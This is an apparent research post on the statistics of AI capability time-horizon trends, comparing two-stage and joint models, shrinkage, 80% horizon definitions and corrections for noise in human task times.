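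METR researcher Ajeya Cotra took the high estimate seriously but did not accept the exact number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Later evidence shows why a joint model shouldn't assume that growth has stayed constant. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR studied test scores from inside Anthropic and found that progress became about twice as fast around October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The data included three internal AI models stronger than any public one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the public models alone could also fit a single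 step up at Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, but that the internal models rule this out. These scores are a different measure from METR's time horizons, but a joint model with one straight line would at first treat either a step or a faster trend as unusually large scatter.

Shrinkage hides much less of a jump when the measurement is precise. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard error of 0.2 doublings, its weight would be 0.86 and most of its distance from the line would remain. With the actual data, the interval around its separate estimate includes the 6.7 hours the line predicts, so that estimate cannot establish a jump either. If more AI models came out above the line, a joint model with a flexible trend would gradually attribute less of the difference to error.

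The assumed trend still matters in the meantime. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different growth curves fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from them which trend an uncertain horizon should move towards. For Mythos Preview, shrinking towards the line through all six earlier AI models gives a horizon of about 10 hours, while shrinking towards the steeper line through the five from 2025 gives about 12.6 hours.

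METR could publish the separate and shrunken horizons side by side, with the shrunken ones calculated under more than one trend. Readers looking for a sudden jump could use the separate estimate and its full interval, while those who need a single best guess could use the shrunken one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the separate estimate would be 12 hours and the shrunken one about 7.6 hours, and the difference would show how much the trend lowers the estimate.

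## When do the two procedures give the same answer?

The two-stage procedure and a joint model give the same growth rate if they use the same equations and the first stage passes on all the runs' information about the horizons. When the errors are normally distributed, this information consists of the estimated horizons, their standard errors and the correlations between their errors. METR's second stage uses only the estimated horizons. A difference between METR's doubling time and a joint model's can therefore come from lost information or from different equations.

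### A proof for normal errors

Put the estimated log horizons in a column $\mathbf{y}$ and the true ones in a column $\boldsymbol\theta$. Let $\mathbf{C}$ be the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, with entries $C_{jk}$. Stage one gives

$$\mathbf{y} = \boldsymbol\theta + \mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{m} \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{C})$$

and the true log horizons scatter around the trend:

$$\boldsymbol\theta = \mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta + \mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v} \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \tau^2\mathbf{I})$$

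Here $\mathbf{X}$ has a column of ones and a column of release dates, $\boldsymbol\beta$ contains the height and slope of the line, and $\mathbf{I}$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the scatter and the measurement errors are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathbf{y} \sim N(\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta, \mathbf{V}), \qquad \mathbf{V} = \mathbf{C} + \tau^2\mathbf{I}$$

Generalised least squares finds the line that makes $\mathbf{y}$ most probable under this distribution:

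$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta} = (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

A joint model never calculates $\mathbf{y}$. It takes the probability of the runs for each possible set of true horizons and averages it over the horizons that the trend allows:

$$L(\boldsymbol\beta, \tau) = \int \Pr(\text{runs} \mid \boldsymbol\theta)\; N(\boldsymbol\theta;\, \mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta,\, \tau^2\mathbf{I})\; d\boldsymbol\theta$$

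Suppose that $\Pr(\text{runs} \mid \boldsymbol\theta)$, as a function of $\boldsymbol\theta$, is proportional to a normal density with mean $\mathbf{y}$ and covariance $\mathbf{C}$. The integral is then a constant times $N(\mathbf{y};\, \mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta,\, \mathbf{V})$, the function that generalised least squares maximises. For any given $\tau$, the two methods therefore give the same slope and standard error.

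Ordinary least squares also gives this slope if all the standard errors are equal and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The unshared part of the error then has the same variance for every AI model, so every model gets the same weight.

### Repairing the second stage

Replacing ordinary least squares with generalised least squares fixes this, but requires an estimate of $\mathbf{C}$. A bootstrap can provide the estimate if each round draws one sample of tasks and uses it for every AI model. The analyst records all the log horizons in each round and calculates their covariances across rounds.

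For the six AI models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, replacing ordinary least squares with generalised least squares barely changes the estimated doubling time. Ordinary least squares gave 152 days. Generalised least squares gives 153 days if the errors are independent and $\tau$ is 0.5 doublings, and 152 days if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7 and $\tau$ is 0.22. If the five AI models of 2025 share errors with each other but not with GPT-4, the estimate is 148 days, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 192. Shared errors cancel in comparisons between the 2025 models, so generalised least squares gives more weight to growth within 2025, which was faster.

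Weighting each AI model by $1/s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is its standard error, is a common shortcut, but it assumes that $\tau$ is zero. *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates* (Lewis and Linzer, 2005) tested the shortcut on simulated datasets of 30 observations. In one experiment, measurement error caused 70% of the variance around the line, and the error variance of the noisiest observation was typically about 200 times that of the most precise one. The typical error in the slope was 0.228 with the shortcut, 0.211 with ordinary least squares and 0.189 with a version of generalised least squares that estimates $\tau$. The shortcut's average standard error was only 0.158, so its intervals were much too narrow. It did better than ordinary least squares only when measurement error caused at least 80% of the variance.

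Lewis and Linzer also point out that no single-step method can do better than a regression on the true values. For the six AI models, with the correlation of 0.7, knowing the true horizons would reduce the standard error of the growth rate from 0.17 to 0.10 doublings a year. Under the conditions of the proof, a joint model fitted to the existing runs would still have a standard error of 0.17, because it uses no more information than the repaired second stage.

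### What medical trials show

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they combine several trials of one treatment. They can estimate the treatment's effect in each trial and average the estimates, or fit one statistical model to all the patients' records. Each trial corresponds to an AI model, and each patient corresponds to one of that model's runs.

In *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data*, Burke, Ensor and Riley (2016) applied both procedures to ten trials of treatments for high blood pressure. The joint estimate of the average reduction was 10.16 mmHg, with an interval of 8.06 to 12.27. The two-stage estimate was 10.17 mmHg, with an interval of 8.07 to 12.27.

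In an analysis by Burke and colleagues, changing the assumptions made more difference than changing the number of stages. They used the same trials to estimate how much higher smokers' blood pressure was at follow-up, adjusting for treatment and initial blood pressure. When each trial had its own adjustments, both approaches gave 1.76 mmHg. When the single fit treated the adjustments as correlated draws from a common distribution, its estimate fell to 1.52. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two‐stage or not two‐stage?*, likewise attribute many disagreements to modelling assumptions and estimation methods. So repairing METR's second stage would not necessarily make its doubling time agree with Moss's.

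Ignoring correlations caused a larger gap between the two procedures in five trials of selegiline, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The trials measured patients' mental function at different sets of times. At four months, the single fit estimated a benefit of 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.48. A two-stage analysis that treated each time separately estimated 0.75, with a standard error of 0.57. When the second stage included the correlations, the estimate fell to 0.33 and the standard error to 0.47, almost the same as in the single fit.

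The correlations mattered because they let a trial without a four-month measurement contribute through its results at other times. METR's AI models mostly attempt the same tasks, so fewer results are missing. This may be why including the correlations changes the six-model doubling time by only a few days.

### AI models that pass nearly everything

The proof fails when the likelihood of an AI model's horizon is far from a normal curve. Suppose an AI model with a steepness of 1 passes five unrelated 16-hour tasks. With $h$ in hours, the probability of this result is

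$$\left(\frac{h}{h + 16}\right)^5$$

The probability that the AI model passes all these tasks is 3% if its horizon is 16 hours, 33% if it is 64 hours and 62% if it is 160 hours, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the horizon gets longer. If the model also passes every other task, stage one produces no finite estimate or standard error for stage two to use. A joint model can use the whole curve of probability against horizon, which gives strong evidence against a 16-hour horizon but little evidence about whether the horizon is 160 or 320 hours.

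If an AI model passes every task, a two-stage analyst has to leave it out or invent a value for its time horizon. Leaving it out will usually make growth look too slow, because such models tend to be the newest and strongest.

Burke and colleagues describe a similar problem in nine small studies of brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. In three of them, the scan detected every patient who had the disease. The log odds of a 100% detection rate are infinite, so the two-stage analysis added 0.5 to each count. It estimated an overall detection rate of 85%, compared with 90% from a single fit without this adjustment. The estimated variance between studies was 0.37 in the two-stage analysis and 0.97 in the single fit.

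Passing the full likelihood curve from stage one to stage two would solve this problem. Stage one could report the likelihood at a few hundred possible horizons, and stage two could use those values to calculate the integral numerically. METR's curves use fixed task difficulties and treat runs as independent, so a separate table for each AI model would be enough. If the AI models shared estimated task effects, stage one would have to report a joint likelihood for all their abilities.

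### A difficulty scale estimated from the same runs

METR's stage one takes task difficulties from human times. If it estimated them from the runs instead, an error in one task's difficulty would affect the estimate for every AI model that attempted the task, and $\mathbf{C}$ would have to include this uncertainty.

Errors in the difficulty slope, $\gamma$, are harder to include because they stretch or compress the whole scale of log horizons. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, so a 3% error in $\gamma$ changes the gap by about 0.2 doublings. The resulting errors in the log horizons depend on the horizons themselves, so the analyst can no longer fix $\mathbf{C}$ in advance. A two-stage analysis that omits this uncertainty could give the same doubling time as a joint model but too narrow an interval.

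### Different estimates of the scatter

Generalised least squares also needs a value for $\tau$, and the usual ways of estimating it can give different values. In the blood-pressure trials, Burke and colleagues obtained values of $\tau^2$ between 3.07 and 7.13, depending on the method. The estimated average reduction ranged only from 9.85 to 10.17 mmHg, but the widest interval was about 1.6 times as wide as the narrowest. When both approaches used restricted maximum likelihood, their estimates of $\tau^2$ were 7.10 and 7.13.

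Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the scatter because the fitted line passes closer to the points than the true line does. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this, which for six AI models roughly means dividing the sum of squared distances by 4 instead of 6. With a correlation of 0.7 between measurement errors, the estimate of $\tau$ would be about 0.22 doublings with restricted maximum likelihood and about 0.1 with ordinary maximum likelihood. The doubling time would barely change, but its interval would be about a fifth narrower with the lower value.

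*Correction for Item Response Theory Latent Trait Measurement Error* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2019) found the same contrast between growth and scatter in simulations of students who take four tests over time. It compared a regression that treats estimated abilities as exact, several regressions that account for the standard errors of those estimates, and a Bayesian model fitted in one step. The table gives average errors for 200 students in the setting where growth varied more between students.

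| Method | Error in average growth | Error in residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, abilities treated as exact | +5% | +94% |
| Two stages, corrected by maximum likelihood | +2% | +43% |
| One step | +4% | +6% |

All three methods estimated growth fairly well, but the uncorrected regression's estimate of scatter included much of the measurement error. The correction removed only about half of this excess, partly because the standard errors from stage one were inaccurate. Wang and colleagues treated the question difficulties as known, so their simulations do not test what happens when a statistical model must also estimate the difficulty scale.

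### Why shrunken abilities make poor data

Some item response programs pull each ability towards the average of all the test-takers. Using these shrunken abilities in a second regression can make growth look too slow. If $\mu$ is the average log horizon and every AI model gets the same weight $w$, the shrunken estimate is

$$\tilde\theta_j = w\,y_j + (1-w)\,\mu$$

The average $\mu$ is the same for every release date, so the slope of the shrunken estimates is $w$ times the slope of the original estimates, and the doubling time is too long by a factor of $1/w$.

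If the errors were independent, $w$ would be about 0.96 for the six AI models, and the doubling time would rise from 152 to 159 days. For the five models from 2025, whose horizons are closer together, $w$ would be about 0.76, and the doubling time would rise from 118 to 155 days.

Shrinking each AI model's estimate towards the trend line's value at its release date preserves the slope but makes the scatter too small. With the usual weights, the variance of the shrunken estimates around the line is $w\tau^2$ instead of $\tau^2$, so a second regression on these estimates would underestimate the uncertainty in the growth rate.

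von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, illustrate shrinkage with basketball players from two schools. Players at one school make 50% of their free throws on average and players at the other make 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each school. If a player makes 6 of 10 throws, the best estimate of their long-run success rate is 53% at the first school and 67% at the second. If the analyst ignored the schools and shrank every player towards 60%, the estimated gap between the schools would fall from 20 points to about 10.

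Education surveys deal with this problem using plausible values, which are random draws from the range of abilities consistent with a student's answers and background. Mislevy (1991), in *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples*, is the standard reference for the method. For AI models, the analyst would fit a statistical model that includes release dates and draw perhaps 20 complete sets of abilities from it. Each set gives a separate regression, and the estimated growth rate is the average of the 20 slopes. With $M$ sets, its variance is

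$$\bar U + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

where $\bar U$ is the average squared standard error and $B$ is the variance of the slopes between sets.

The random draws restore the missing scatter by adding a variance of $(1-w)\tau^2$ to the $w\tau^2$ of the shrunken estimates, which gives $\tau^2$. Averaging the draws for each AI model before the regression would remove the added variance and return the shrunken estimates, and von Davier and colleagues warn against it.

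Plausible values avoid the bias in the slope only if the statistical model used to draw them includes release dates. If it leaves them out, the estimated slope would still be $w$ times the true one. With the dates included, the method is close to a joint model. Adams, Wilson and Wu (1997), in *Multilevel Item Response Models*, show that their two-level model, fitted in a single step, is formally equivalent to the plausible-value procedures of the main US school survey.

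Plausible values would let METR's readers run their own regressions without refitting the model to thousands of runs. But Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014) found that the standard way of generating them works well when ability is the outcome, as in a time horizon trend, and gives biased results when ability is the predictor. For example, it could bias a study of whether more capable AI models bring in more revenue.

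### How a wrong trend affects the horizons

The main argument against joint fitting is that a mistake in one equation can distort the estimates in the others. Suppose a scoring error doubles Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon. In METR's procedure, GPT-5's estimated horizon stays the same. In a joint model with $\tau$ at 0.5 doublings and independent errors, the trend line rises and increases GPT-5's estimate from about 193 minutes to 212, even though GPT-5's results have not changed.

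A trend with the wrong shape systematically distorts the estimated horizons. If growth was faster in 2025, a straight line from GPT-4 onwards will be too high for early 2025 and too low for the end of the year. Shrinking the estimates towards that line gives horizons of 69 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 302 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, while shrinking them towards the steeper 2025 line gives 64 and 335 minutes. Shrinking towards the straight line would therefore hide some of the faster growth.

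The equation that links difficulty to human time can cause similar problems. If difficulty levels off for very long tasks but the equation's predictions keep rising, the joint model will overestimate the difficulty of long tasks that few AI models have passed. It will then overestimate the ability of an AI model that passes them. The error is smaller for tasks with many passes and failures, because their own results largely determine their estimated difficulty.

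Wang and colleagues make this argument for psychological tests. They warn that in a joint fit, a mistake in one part of the model can change what an estimated quantity means, which is called interpretational confounding. In a time horizon trend, "ability" would reflect what the analyst expected from the release date as well as performance on the tasks. Separate fits prevent this, but the trend will still be wrong if its shape is wrong, and errors in stage one, such as inaccurate human times, will still affect the horizons.

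### Cutting the feedback

A cut model keeps the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty but prevents the trend from influencing the abilities. An ordinary joint model estimates the abilities and the trend from their combined posterior distribution. A cut model replaces that distribution with

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\boldsymbol\theta, \boldsymbol\beta, \tau) = p(\boldsymbol\theta \mid \text{runs})\; p(\boldsymbol\beta, \tau \mid \boldsymbol\theta)$$

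The analyst draws a set of abilities from a fit that does not use release dates, then fits a trend to that set and draws a slope from the result. Repeating this many times gives a range for the doubling time. METR's bootstrap similarly calculates new horizons in each round before fitting a line through them.

The two-stage procedure gives a wider interval than a joint model. Its second fit treats each drawn ability as exact, although the draw contains the measurement error in the original results and further random variation of about the same size. If the errors are independent with standard error $s$, the draws scatter around the line with variance $\tau^2 + 2s^2$. Differences between the sets of draws add another $s^2$, so the variance of the slope is roughly proportional to $\tau^2 + 3s^2$, compared with $\tau^2 + s^2$ in a joint model. If $s$ equals $\tau$, the two-stage interval is about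 40% wider.

In a cut model, the trend also can't improve the horizon estimates for poorly measured AI models. An AI model that passes every task may have an almost unlimited range of plausible horizons, and extreme draws from that range can greatly change the slope. A narrow prior on ability would prevent this, but if it ignored release dates, it would again make growth look too slow.

An analyst can also put the cut between difficulty and human time, much as BRIDGE does. This keeps mistakes in the human times from affecting the difficulty estimates, but it also means that the human times can't help to estimate the difficulty of tasks that no AI model has solved.

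Generalised least squares is usually a better compromise for estimating the trend. It leaves the separately estimated horizons unchanged and uses $\mathbf{C}$ to avoid counting measurement error as scatter. For an AI model with no clear upper limit on its horizon, the analyst would still need the full likelihood curve.

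## How is a horizon in minutes read off a joint model?

A joint model estimates each AI model's ability, which has no units. The AI model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the average task's difficulty equals that ability. If difficulty rises linearly with the log of that time, an error in the slope, $\gamma$, changes the doubling time by the same percentage.

The straight line has good support over the whole range of task lengths. Liu and colleagues found a roughly straight relationship across the benchmarks with human times. The relationship is much weaker within a single collection of tasks. chelsea, a commenter on LessWrong, calculated from the TH1 data that human time explains 27% of the variation in difficulty among SWAA tasks, 48% among HCAST tasks and 1% among RE-Bench tasks. Human time explains 83% of the variation across the whole suite, based on the correlation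 of −0.91.

A narrow range of task lengths lowers these percentages, and the RE-Bench tasks all take about eight hours. But HCAST tasks range from a minute to 30 hours, and about half of their variation is still unexplained. The estimate of $\gamma$ therefore depends heavily on the contrast between SWAA tasks, which take seconds, and HCAST tasks, which take minutes or hours.

### A conversion with a flat stretch

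Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight line on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their Model 1 is the shared-slope fit with a flexible curve, $f$, in place of log human time:

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a\,(\theta_j - f(\log t_i))$$

The curve is a monotone spline, which is made of smoothly joined cubic pieces and can rise or stay level but never fall. All AI models share the same curve.

Model 2 uses the same kind of curve for average difficulty, and adds the task and family effects that let tasks of the same length differ. Its success rate for a random task of length $t$ is an average over the possible difficulties:

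$$p_j(t) = E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta_j-b)}}\right], \qquad b \sim N\big(f(\log t),\, s(t)^2\big)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the combined spread of the task and family effects for tasks of length $t$. The program then searches for the human time at which $p_j(t)$ is 50% or 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the data into five parts to test the fits. They kept each of the 79 task families within a single part, so that no fit was tested on a near copy of a task it had been fitted to. They used four measures of accuracy, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 scores. The log score and the Brier score measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the other two measures test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. The total penalty is lowest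 when the horizon is at the task length where the AI model actually passes 80% of its runs.

Both new statistical models beat the shared-slope fit on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the fitted curves are nearly the same, so the study gives little reason to revise recent horizons.

The improvement comes from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where $f$ is nearly flat, so a typical 30-minute task is barely harder for AI models than a typical 2-minute task. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

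Horizons in the flat stretch are also hard to estimate, because a small change in ability changes them a lot. If the curve is a quarter as steep there as elsewhere, an error in ability that would normally change a horizon by half a doubling changes it by two doublings. Some of Model 2's estimates of these horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

This could affect the doubling time, because GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is in the flat stretch and GPT-4 has the most influence on the line in the six-model example. Doubling GPT-4's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 152 days to about 184, and halving it would shorten the doubling time to about 130.

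Nguyen and Fithian also tried a two-step version, estimating the difficulties first and then fitting $f$ to them. It predicted nearly as well as Models 1 and 2, which suggests that the shape of the conversion matters more than fitting everything at once.

### Steady ability or steady horizons?

With a curved conversion, the doubling time depends on the horizon's current length. The local slope of the curve, $f'$, replaces $\gamma$:

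$$\text{doubling time at horizon } h = \frac{f'(\log h)\,\ln 2}{\delta}$$

Ability and log horizon can both grow at a constant rate only where the curve that converts one to the other is straight. Suppose ability grows by 1.66 units a year, and the curve's slope is 1 except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is 0.25. The horizon then doubles about every five weeks in that range and every five months elsewhere. It would take about five months to get from 2 minutes to 30, compared with almost 20 months if the slope were 1 throughout. Conversely, if the horizon had doubled every five months throughout, ability must have grown only a quarter as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it did elsewhere.

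Nguyen and Fithian rescaled Model 2's abilities with a straight line and found that they matched METR's log horizons closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The remaining differences are about 6% as large as the spread of the log horizons. For AI models as spread out as the six in the example, a typical difference would be about 10% of a horizon. Model 2's own horizons, which use the curved conversion, are visibly further from METR's than the rescaled abilities are.

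METR's plot is therefore almost exactly a plot of ability with the axis labelled in minutes. If the flat stretch is real, the straight trend is evidence that ability grew steadily, and horizons in the strict sense must have risen quickly from 2 to 30 minutes. Ability has a clear meaning of its own, because each extra unit multiplies an AI model's odds of success on each task by the same factor.

Nguyen and Fithian say the two measures match because the flat stretch is short and each ability estimate depends on results from the whole suite. The measures would have differed if the curve had been further from a straight line.

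AI models released since early 2025 mostly have horizons above 30 minutes, where the conversion is nearly a straight line, so their growth looks similar on either measure. But TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to follow the same line. Forecasting month-long horizons therefore requires both a forecast of ability and a guess about how difficult month-long tasks are for AI models.

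### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

In a joint model with normally distributed task effects, the 50% horizon is the same for an average task and for a random one, because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out. At 80% they don't cancel out, so the two horizons differ. Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and every task has a discrimination of 1. Its chance of passing an average 15-minute task is 80%. In Moss's estimates, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If the 15-minute task is that much harder, the chance falls to 46%, and if it is easier by the same amount, the chance rises only to 95%. The average of those two chances is about 70%, compared with 80% for the average task.

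*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. Moss prefers the marginal horizon for practical use, since someone with a new task rarely knows whether it is unusually hard.

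| 80% horizon (minutes) | Typical, Moss | METR | Marginal, Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.1 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 42 | 5 |

The second row comes from a reply by Thomas Kwa of METR, who compared METR's value with the last point on Moss's plots and thought that point was for Claude Opus 4.5. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long because METR ignores differences between tasks of the same length.

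Kwa disagreed about what METR's curve measures. METR fits the curve to every run on every task, so the results near one hour include unusually hard one-hour tasks as well as easy ones. METR does not calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot obtain the typical horizon. Kwa thought METR's values were closer to marginal ones and probably too short, because errors in the human times flatten the curve.

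Barry agreed that the shape of METR's logistic curve should account for the differences between tasks. He defines a horizon by the expected success rate on a single attempt, which is also a marginal definition. The choice between typical and marginal horizons therefore does not explain why his 80% values were about twice METR's while Moss's were far below METR's. Moss accepted that METR's approach does not give the typical horizon, but doubted that an ordinary logistic curve could capture the marginal one without explicitly averaging over the task effects.

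### Why the two definitions differ so much

A standard approximation supports Kwa and Barry on this point. If every task has the same discrimination $a$, averaging a logistic curve over normal task effects gives almost another logistic curve, with a lower steepness:

$$a^* = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\pi a^2\sigma^2/8}}$$

Taking $\gamma$ as 1, the ratio of the two 80% horizons is

$$\frac{h^{\text{typical}}}{h^{\text{marginal}}} = 4^{\,1/a^* - 1/a}$$

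With $\sigma$ at 1.51, the ratio is 1.7 for a discrimination of 1 and 2.2 for a discrimination of 2, and it approaches a limit of 3.7 as discrimination increases. Moss's $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which raises this limit to about 3.8. In Moss's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio is 21.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 26.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes implies a discrimination of about 1.33. The formula then gives a marginal steepness of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 implied by METR's shared-slope fit. METR's curve therefore seems to already include the spread in difficulty, as Barry expected. The marginal 80% horizon would be about 11 minutes, which is close to METR's 15 minutes and far from 0.8 minutes. The same calculation gives a marginal 80% horizon of about an hour for Claude Opus 4.5.

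Moss attributes the gap to the spread in difficulty, but this can explain only a small part of it. The gap may also arise because Moss gives each task its own discrimination. As Barry pointed out, a marginal horizon must average over this variation too. Every AI model has close to a 50% chance of success on a task with a discrimination near zero, however short the task is, and many such tasks would keep the average success rate down.

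The table shows how much the discriminations would have to vary to produce Moss's result. Its entries are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's expected success rates on randomly chosen 0.8-minute tasks, and Moss's result requires 80%. They assume that the logarithms of the discriminations follow a normal distribution, as does an example in the documentation for Stan, the program that Moss used. The required variation also depends on whether the "typical" task's discrimination of 1.33 is the median or the average, which is higher.

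| Standard deviation of log discrimination | 1.33 is the median | 1.33 is the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 94% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 81% |
| 2 | 89% | 73% |

Varying discriminations could therefore explain the rest of the gap, but only if their average is 1.33 and their standard deviation is about 1.5. One standard deviation would then multiply or divide a task's discrimination by 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have at most a 60% chance of success on about a sixth of 48-second tasks. Refitting Moss's public code with one common discrimination would show how much of the gap remains.

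Even if this explains the arithmetic, the marginal horizon could still be wrong. A joint model estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for each of the 228 existing tasks, so it can predict those tasks well. But the marginal horizon applies to new tasks, whose difficulties and discriminations have to come from the fitted distributions. If those distributions have the wrong shape, or the easiest tasks also tend to have high discriminations, the marginal horizon will be wrong even if the model seems to fit the existing tasks well. Testing on held-out task families, as Nguyen and Fithian did, would detect this problem.

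A check with fewer assumptions is also evidence against the 0.8 minutes. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* uses isotonic regression, which fits success rates with the only constraint that they never rise as tasks get longer. It gives 80% horizons of 21.7 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 1.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. These are marginal rather than typical horizons, because they come from the results on all tasks. The Opus 4.5 figure is about twice METR's 42 minutes, the same ratio Barry reported for the strongest AI models. METR's 80% horizons are therefore more likely to be too short than ten times too long.

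The choice of definition has little effect on the doubling time if the spread of difficulties is the same at all lengths. With a straight trend, Moss's typical 80% horizon reaches one month of work in February 2029, and the marginal 80% horizon reaches it in October 2030. The marginal horizon is shorter by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at 4.3 months each. The whole delay therefore comes from its lower starting point.

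### Noise in the human times

The conversion also depends on human times, which are uncertain. METR's March 2026 note estimated this uncertainty using tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both a researcher's estimate and a measured time. One person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logs around the true value, a factor of about 2.2. Averaging $n$ successful attempts reduces this to $0.78/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.39 for four attempts. A researcher's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.05, a factor of about 2.9. The note treats SWAA times as free of noise.

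METR thinks its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. If the overestimate is the same percentage at every task length, it does not change the doubling time.

Random errors do affect the trend, because they make difficulty look less closely related to human time. Some tasks listed as very long are really shorter, and are easier than their listed times suggest. Some tasks listed as very short are really longer and harder. The line relating difficulty to listed time is therefore too flat:

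$$\gamma_{\text{fitted}} \approx \gamma \times \frac{\text{variance of true log times}}{\text{variance of listed log times}}$$

This bias appears small by a rough calculation. If the tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, the variance of the listed times would be about 11.2. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's value, each with a noise variance of 1.10. If every other task outside SWAA had two successful attempts, the average noise variance would be about 0.45. The fitted $\gamma$ would then be about 4% too low, and a doubling time of 131 days would be about five days too short.

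The noise is concentrated in the longest tasks, though, so it affects the newest AI models most. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* found in the original data that leaving out the tasks with estimated times hardly changed the forecast date for month-long horizons. The *Notes* suggests that METR's estimates might be good, or that AI models never passed most of those tasks anyway. If models always fail a task, listing its time as 10 hours or 20 makes little difference. The second explanation no longer applies to the newest horizons, because AI models now pass some of the longest tasks.

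SIMEX, the simulation-extrapolation method in METR's March note, fits this account. For each level of extra noise, $\lambda$, Barry created 200 copies of the data with randomly altered human times, refitted the curves, and modelled the average change in the horizon as

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{c\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the extra noise has the same variance as the noise already in the data. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 estimates the horizon without any noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance raises the horizon on the fitted curve by about 57%, so removing the noise should divide the horizon by 1.57, reducing it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

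That 36% cut is within METR's range of 25 to 40%. Noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for AI models released before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting only the newest horizons lowers the end of the trend line, which lengthens the doubling time. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the six example AI models gives a doubling time of about 145 days with its uncorrected 12-hour horizon and about 151 days with the corrected one.

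Much of the correction depends on the shape of the curve. The shared-slope fit gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes after the correction and a much shorter one before it. The corrected horizon is close to the one from METR's ordinary curve. Noise can flatten the ordinary curve, which lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models.

For 80% horizons, noise usually has the opposite effect and shortens them. If a task listed at 15 minutes really takes two hours, an AI model that fails it looks unreliable on short tasks. Correcting for noise with SIMEX raised Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 9%, or by 19% with only the private tasks. The correction is uncertain, but its direction supports Kwa's view that METR's 80% horizons are too short.

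### Treating the true task length as unknown

SIMEX applies a correction after the fit. A joint model can instead estimate each task's true human time along with its difficulty. Let $t_i$ now be the unknown true time, $x_{ik}$ the time of the $k$th person who completed the task, and $g_i$ a researcher's estimate. With METR's noise levels, the extra equations are

$$\log x_{ik} \sim N(\log t_i,\; 0.78^2), \qquad \log g_i \sim N(\log t_i,\; 1.05^2)$$

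The difficulty equation stays the same but uses the true time. The analyst also needs a distribution for the true times of all tasks, which pulls extreme estimates towards more common lengths.

AI models' results then become evidence about how long a task takes people. Suppose a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, but their results show that it is only as difficult as an average four-hour task. Either the estimate is too high or the task is unusually easy for AI models. If real task effects have a standard deviation of 1.1, the two explanations are about equally plausible, and the best estimate of the true time is about 8 hours 20 minutes. If the 16 hours came instead from four successful human attempts, the estimate would fall only to about 13 hours 40 minutes. These calculations set $\gamma$ to 1 and leave out the pull towards common lengths.

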